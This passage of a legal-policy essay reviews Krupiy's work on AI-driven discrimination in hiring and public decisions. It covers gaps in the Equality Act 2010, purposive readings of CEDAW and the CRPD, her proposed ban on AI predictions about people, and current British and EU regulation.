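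Most of Krupiy's examples involve groups with a known history of disadvantage. A model could also reject people who share a trait that has no name, such as a habit of filling in forms late at night. Krupiy comes close to this when she cites Wachter on software that links people to an ethnic group through their taste in food or music, although that software uses a new clue to identify a familiar group.

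Teo also answers the objections that such a theory leaves nobody to blame and treats technology's effects as inevitable. Krupiy can answer the first, because she identifies the steps in the "process" at which people made choices. The second is harder for her to answer. She says design determines whether the process produces solidarity or segregation, but she also says that representing people as sets of quantities subjugates them. If the representation itself does the harm, a better design can only reduce it.

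### Widening the idea of harm

Krupiy's later work looks beyond individual decisions using media ecology, which treats technologies as environments. *The Value of Media Ecology for Enabling Human Rights Defenders to Advocate* (2024) applies this approach to software that screens job applicants. Krupiy argues that human rights law assumes victims can see and feel a harm, whereas damage to an applicant's mental well-being may appear slowly and be hard to trace to the software. Activists need to detect the harm before they can show that it violates the right to health.

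The technologies also supply data to one another. In *How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Krupiy notes that online activity and information from apps can become inputs to a decision about a person. She now argues that several everyday uses of AI, including in electric toothbrushes, involve an exercise of power over people "by default", whereas in 2020 she put more weight on design, regulation and use.

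Krupiy and McLeod Rogers (2025), in *Mapping artificial intelligence and human intersections*, apply media ecology to human rights law as a whole. The publisher accepted the chapter in March 2022, so it predates the two 2024 articles despite its later publication date. They examine how the internet, computers, smartphones, social media and AI decisions together affect the way people perceive, act and feel. These effects spread from individuals to communities, societies and the global community. A concept of harm limited to one decision about one person would not cover most of these effects, so they want lawyers to rethink both harm and governance, and to interpret existing human rights norms in light of those norms' purpose.

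The wider concept makes legal responsibility harder to assign. If years of phone use, social media and automated screening have together damaged the young mother's confidence, she will struggle to prove which company or public body caused the damage. The concept is better suited to a state's general duty to regulate technology than to an individual claim in court.

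## Discrimination law and the call for a ban

To challenge a rejection in court, an applicant needs to show a narrower kind of harm than the one media ecology describes, and discrimination is the obvious candidate. Since 2021 Krupiy has argued that existing discrimination law leaves out much of what AI does to people. She has proposed new readings of human rights treaties and changes to British legislation, and in April 2024 she asked Parliament for a ban.

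### What the Equality Act misses

GroJIL's *The ascendance of artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that treaties define discrimination as a distinction that is based on a protected characteristic and has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a closed list of these characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably "because of" one of them. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a rule that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify the rule.

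In *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, Krupiy (2024) argues that both definitions assume a direct link between the characteristic and the treatment. A model that works by correlation may provide no such link. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Bart Custers, software marks people down for their shoe size. Men's feet are mostly 220 to 300 millimetres long and women's 210 to 280, so a 240-millimetre foot could belong to a man or a woman.

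That overlap would not defeat every claim. If the software penalised all small sizes, women as a group would do worse, and a woman could argue indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case Krupiy cites, the Supreme Court held that claimants need not show why a rule disadvantages their group, or that it disadvantages every member. In Krupiy's more difficult version, the software lowers its prediction of job performance in an irregular pattern, by 5 per cent for size 37, 12 per cent for size 38, and 10 per cent for both 40 and 44. The people who wear those sizes do not match any group on the statutory list.

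A model's prediction about one person can also depend on other people's circumstances. Krupiy gives the example of an algorithm that predicted a native Spanish speaker would fail her International Baccalaureate Spanish examination. The journalist Meredith Broussard thought this was probably because the algorithm used past grades from the student's school, where most students were from low-income families and ethnic minorities. The Equality Act does not protect people on grounds of social class. Since January 2024, however, section 19A has allowed claims by people who lack a protected characteristic but suffer the same disadvantage as those who have it. Krupiy does not discuss this section, which could help such a student if the algorithm disadvantaged the school's minority students because of their race.

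Disability is a protected characteristic, but a disabled applicant may still struggle to prove a case. Tech Policy Press' *When algorithms learn to discriminate* describes a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 about hiring assessments sold by Aon. The ACLU's client was an autistic job applicant. Nobody had programmed Aon's personality test to detect disability, but the ACLU alleged that the assessments measured traits such as "liveliness" and "positivity", which had no clear connection with the job, and could unfairly screen out disabled people.

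Suppose an autistic woman in Britain applies for an accounting job and takes a similar test. The software rejects her because her answers resemble those of former employees who left early. It has no record of her autism, so direct discrimination is hard to show. To show indirect discrimination, she needs evidence that autistic applicants do worse as a group, but the employer probably does not know which applicants are autistic.

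Section 15 looks more promising. It prohibits unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, and she would not have to compare herself with anyone. But the employer has a defence if it did not know about her disability and had no reasonable way of knowing. It can also argue that the test was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Oxford Human Rights Hub's blog, Krupiy (2024) concentrates on the proportionality defence. Disabilities vary so much that collecting representative data would take enormous effort, and software may reject someone because its data include few similar people. Krupiy fears that organisations will argue that they lack the resources to gather better data or to have a person screen applications. British courts do not accept saving money alone as a justification, although they do accept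 an organisation's need to live within its means. Her concern is therefore reasonable, but the defence is narrower than her post suggests.

### Her proposed changes to the Act

Krupiy proposes two new tests that courts could use separately or together. Under a process test, courts would examine how the decision came about, including the developers' choices, the outcome they told the software to predict, how they optimised it, the applicant's own data, the data of people the model treats as similar, and the data as a whole. Under a harm test, courts would examine whether the outcome harmed a particular person, a group, or both.

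She would also redefine the term "protected characteristic". Any attribute or combination of attributes with predictive value would qualify if its use reduced someone's access to an opportunity by contributing to structural inequality. Structural inequality here means the part institutions play in creating social hierarchies. Members of a group could share an attribute to different degrees, and she suggests a 30 per cent association might be enough. The attribute's influence on the decision would have to be "material, meaningful and not spurious". The computer scientist Hilde Weerts and her colleagues had proposed "significant influence", which Krupiy considers too high a threshold.

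Under this scheme, the autistic applicant would no longer have to prove that her pattern of answers was a proxy for autism. She could use the process test to challenge the developers' decision to predict who would stay longest from records of a workforce that may have included few people like her. The harm would be the lost chance of a job. She would still have to connect her answers to structural inequality, which would be difficult if one small firm used the hiring test and easier if hundreds of employers had bought it and she kept getting the same result.

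The main difficulty is proof. The computer scientist Reuben Binns told Krupiy in May 2024 that computer scientists could not determine how social inequality had affected a particular applicant's chance of a favourable AI decision. Her proposals would require judges to make similar findings, with help from experts and from tools that computer scientists have yet to build. She presents the scheme as an outline and wants to consult affected communities before drafting a full legal test. Custers opposes lengthening the list of protected characteristics, and she calls his scepticism premature. But her outline does not explain how employers would learn in advance which of a model's thousands of variables the law protected, which they would need to know.

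Other proposals would change less. The *AI Bill* drafted by Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) would amend the Equality Act but give an employer a defence if it had audited its system and maintained safeguards afterwards. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry* recommends compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof. Reversing the burden would help the autistic applicant directly, because the employer and its supplier hold the evidence she lacks. It would help people less if the software penalised them for their shoe size, since they would still need a protected characteristic to claim discrimination.

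In a ministerial written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that the Act already covers discrimination resulting from the use of an algorithm. That is correct, but Krupiy objects that many victims cannot fit what happened to them within its definitions.

### Reading older treaties for new technology

Krupiy looked for a solution in international law before she turned to the Equality Act. Her *Meeting the Chimera* (2021) is about CEDAW, the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which does not mention software. She formulates a legal test for digital discrimination, which arises when organisations use AI or other digital systems to make decisions about people. She argues that interpreters can add this test to the convention's existing tools without amending the convention.

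Krupiy uses teleological, or purposive, interpretation. International law requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A purposive reading emphasises the last of these. CEDAW's purpose is to end discrimination against women, and its definition of discrimination already covers harmful effects as well as intentions. Krupiy also had a practical reason to avoid an amendment. In 1995 states approved one on how long CEDAW's supervisory committee could meet, and it had still not come into force when she wrote. She concludes, as she later summarised it for Parliament, that fully automating decisions with AI breaches the convention's prohibition of discrimination.

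Two years later she extended the approach to disability with Martin Scheinin, a law professor at the European University Institute in Florence. In *Disability discrimination in the digital realm*, Krupiy and Scheinin (2023) argue that using AI can "construct a disability". Their argument fits the UN disability convention, the CRPD, which treats disability as resulting from the interaction between a person's impairment and the barriers around them. The autistic applicant may do accounts perfectly well, but the hiring test puts her at a disadvantage by treating the way she answers questions as a sign of a bad employee.

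Krupiy and Scheinin propose a test for digital discrimination based on disability and show how interpreters could incorporate it into the convention. They use it to develop an equivalent test for human rights law in general, which would apply even to people with none of the characteristics the treaties list. It could protect someone whom software penalised for an irregular set of shoe sizes.

According to Krupiy's summary, they also find that states must seek disabled people's consent before subjecting them to a fully or partly automated decision that uses AI. A disabled person may object without having to request reasonable accommodation, the convention's term for adjustments to an individual's needs. This matters because an organisation may refuse an adjustment that would impose a disproportionate or undue burden. In a 2025 talk announced by EUI's *The Convention on the Rights of Persons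 with Disabilities responds to challenges* (2025), Krupiy said states' obligations included creating a set of rights tailored to the digital context.

The employer would therefore have to ask for the applicant's consent before using the test, even if a recruiter made the final choice. If only disabled people had the right to refuse, her refusal might reveal her disability. Krupiy reports that Scheinin extends the consent requirement to CEDAW and to the treaties on racial discrimination and on civil and political rights. Refusing would reveal much less if everyone could do it. Consent would protect her only if the employer offered a fair human assessment instead, because an applicant who expects to lose the job by refusing has little real choice.

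The requirement does not appear in the CRPD's text. The convention mentions consent for medical treatment, experiments and marriage, but contains no rule on automated decisions. A defender of the requirement could point to the convention's general principles, such as individual autonomy and the freedom to make one's own choices. A sceptical government could reply that it accepted a duty not to discriminate, and that software which treats disabled people fairly does not breach that duty just because nobody asked them first. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a consent rule applies even when the outcome is fair.

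The two sides also disagree about how far interpreters may develop a treaty after states have ratified it. *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* finds that digital issues are already changing human rights law, and warns that the changes may raise concerns about whether that law is politically acceptable. The committees that supervise these treaties could adopt Krupiy's readings, but their concluding observations do not bind states in the way treaty text does, as Just Security notes of the CEDAW Committee. The applicant could not rely on either convention alone in a British employment tribunal, because Parliament has not made them part of domestic law. She could complain to the UN disability committee after exhausting her remedies at home, but its decision would not bind the government.

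### From reserved decisions to a ban

In April 2024 Krupiy submitted written evidence (AIG0002) to a parliamentary committee examining the use of AI in government. She told the committee that AI suits tasks in which fixed parameters determine what can happen, even if there are several ways to reach the result. Planning a route for gritting lorries would probably be such a task. In her view, human behaviour does not fit this description because people are complex and unpredictable and act in complicated social settings. She said the government should not use AI to decide, for example, which educational opportunities students receive or whether to take a child into care.

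Krupiy's other main argument, which draws on the legal scholar Riikka Koulu, is that people lack the capacity to supervise complex systems. An AI-generated explanation may not show a rejected person what to change, and it can hide that the decision depended on race. She does not think staff training would solve the problem, because checking a single prediction properly would take lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists, and would be very expensive.

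She concluded that legislation should prohibit full or partial reliance on AI to predict people's behaviour or make decisions about them, and that public authorities should obtain informed consent before using AI technology that affects an individual. Her evidence concerned government, but her proposed ban, as worded, would also cover private employers.

This goes well beyond her 2020 article, in which she wanted to reserve for humans the decisions that depend on judging someone's capabilities, and thought the risks of partial automation varied with the software's purpose. By April 2024 she wanted the law to treat partial and full automation as equally risky. But in her Oxford post of 7 March 2024, Krupiy had asked only for a ban "in some contexts", and in her Equality Act article that autumn she set out tests for judging AI decisions without calling for a ban. Courts would need such tests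 if Parliament rejected the ban, but she does not explain how the two proposals fit together.

### Would people do better?

Inaccuracy is a weak reason to ban software if the people who replace it are no more accurate. Social workers who consider taking a child into care also have to predict what the parents will do, which is difficult if human behaviour is too unpredictable for a model. Krupiy gives the committee no comparison of error rates. In 2020 she answered that human readers can notice an unfair pattern and report it, but they need time to do so and must be willing to speak up.

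Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, raised a similar objection at a hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He asked whether AI was different in principle from the social sciences, which have long used statistics to predict behaviour and avoid individuals' whims. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a law reform charity, replied that public law requires a decision about a person to take account of that person's circumstances. Her reply is a better argument for Krupiy's position than the software's inaccuracy, because it would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than people. But it supports a duty to assess each person individually, and Lefley accepted that officials could combine predictions with such an assessment. Krupiy's ban would prohibit that combination.

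Language models can read an applicant's whole file, including an explanation of how autism affects her answers, which weakens Krupiy's complaint that software uses only a few data points. But they can still discriminate in ways that are hard to see. Krupiy cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned lower intelligence scores to people who said "she been pulling", a form used in African American English, than to those who said "she's been pulling". Programmers' efforts to correct the models had made the prejudice harder to detect. A well-written explanation from such a model could give a recruiter false confidence.

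A ban on partial use might also remove tools that help disabled people. Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on disability, wrote in *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2022) that AI could be of "enormous benefit" to them, though he also examined its risks. Krupiy and Scheinin likewise accept that AI can be beneficial for some purposes. Software that captions an interview for a deaf applicant would probably remain lawful, because it does not predict her behaviour or decide whether to hire her. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a tool that identifies people who are probably missing out on a disability benefit, because it makes a prediction about each of them even if an official then checks it.

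The scope of the ban depends partly on Krupiy's wording, which varies between predicting "behaviour" and predictions "about people". The second phrase could cover a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of infection. Her distinction between fixed parameters and human behaviour suggests that she means only predictions of behaviour, but she offers no exemption for beneficial uses. Legislation could ban adverse decisions based on AI predictions and still allow officials to use the same predictions to offer help. This would protect the benefit claimant, but officials would have to make sure that a tool designed to find people in need was not later used to investigate them.

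### How far current law goes

British law distinguishes between full and partial automation, a distinction Krupiy rejects. Data protection law used to prohibit fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they inform the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. But if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that campaigning organisations would say the Act had "watered down" existing protections.

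The autistic applicant's protection depends largely on whether her test answers count as health data. If they do not, the employer can use software to reject her without her consent, but she can ask for a person to reconsider. If a recruiter is meaningfully involved from the start, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The Equality Act still applies, but she would face the problems of proof described above.

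The European Union's AI Act is stricter about hiring, but it does not ban software that scores applicants. It prohibits practices such as social scoring and some uses of emotion recognition. According to OpenGlobalRights' *When algorithms decide who belongs*, it classes recruitment screening as "high risk" and requires transparency, human oversight and measures against bias. In March 2024, after the European Parliament had voted for the Act but before member states gave their final approval, Krupiy urged them to revise it to comply with the bans on discrimination in human rights treaties. They adopted it that May. Its reliance on human oversight conflicts with her view that people cannot oversee these systems adequately.

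The high-risk duties for recruitment systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). British employers will have to comply if they use the results of such systems in the EU.

In Britain, Krupiy has continued to call for legislation. In *The UK's approach to governing AI risks exacerbating inequalities*, Krupiy (2025) warned that the Labour government risked failing in its mission to create a more equal society unless it changed how it governed AI. Lefley's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights partly supports this criticism. She pointed out that the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which she described as essentially an industrial strategy.

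Krupiy also answered a call for evidence on equality law in 2025, and that September she made a submission to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into human rights and AI. Newcastle's repository lists the submission (Krupiy, 2025, in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry*), but the text is under embargo. The committee held its final evidence session on 25 February 2026, when members questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, technology companies told the committee they would welcome more consistent regulatory standards around the world.
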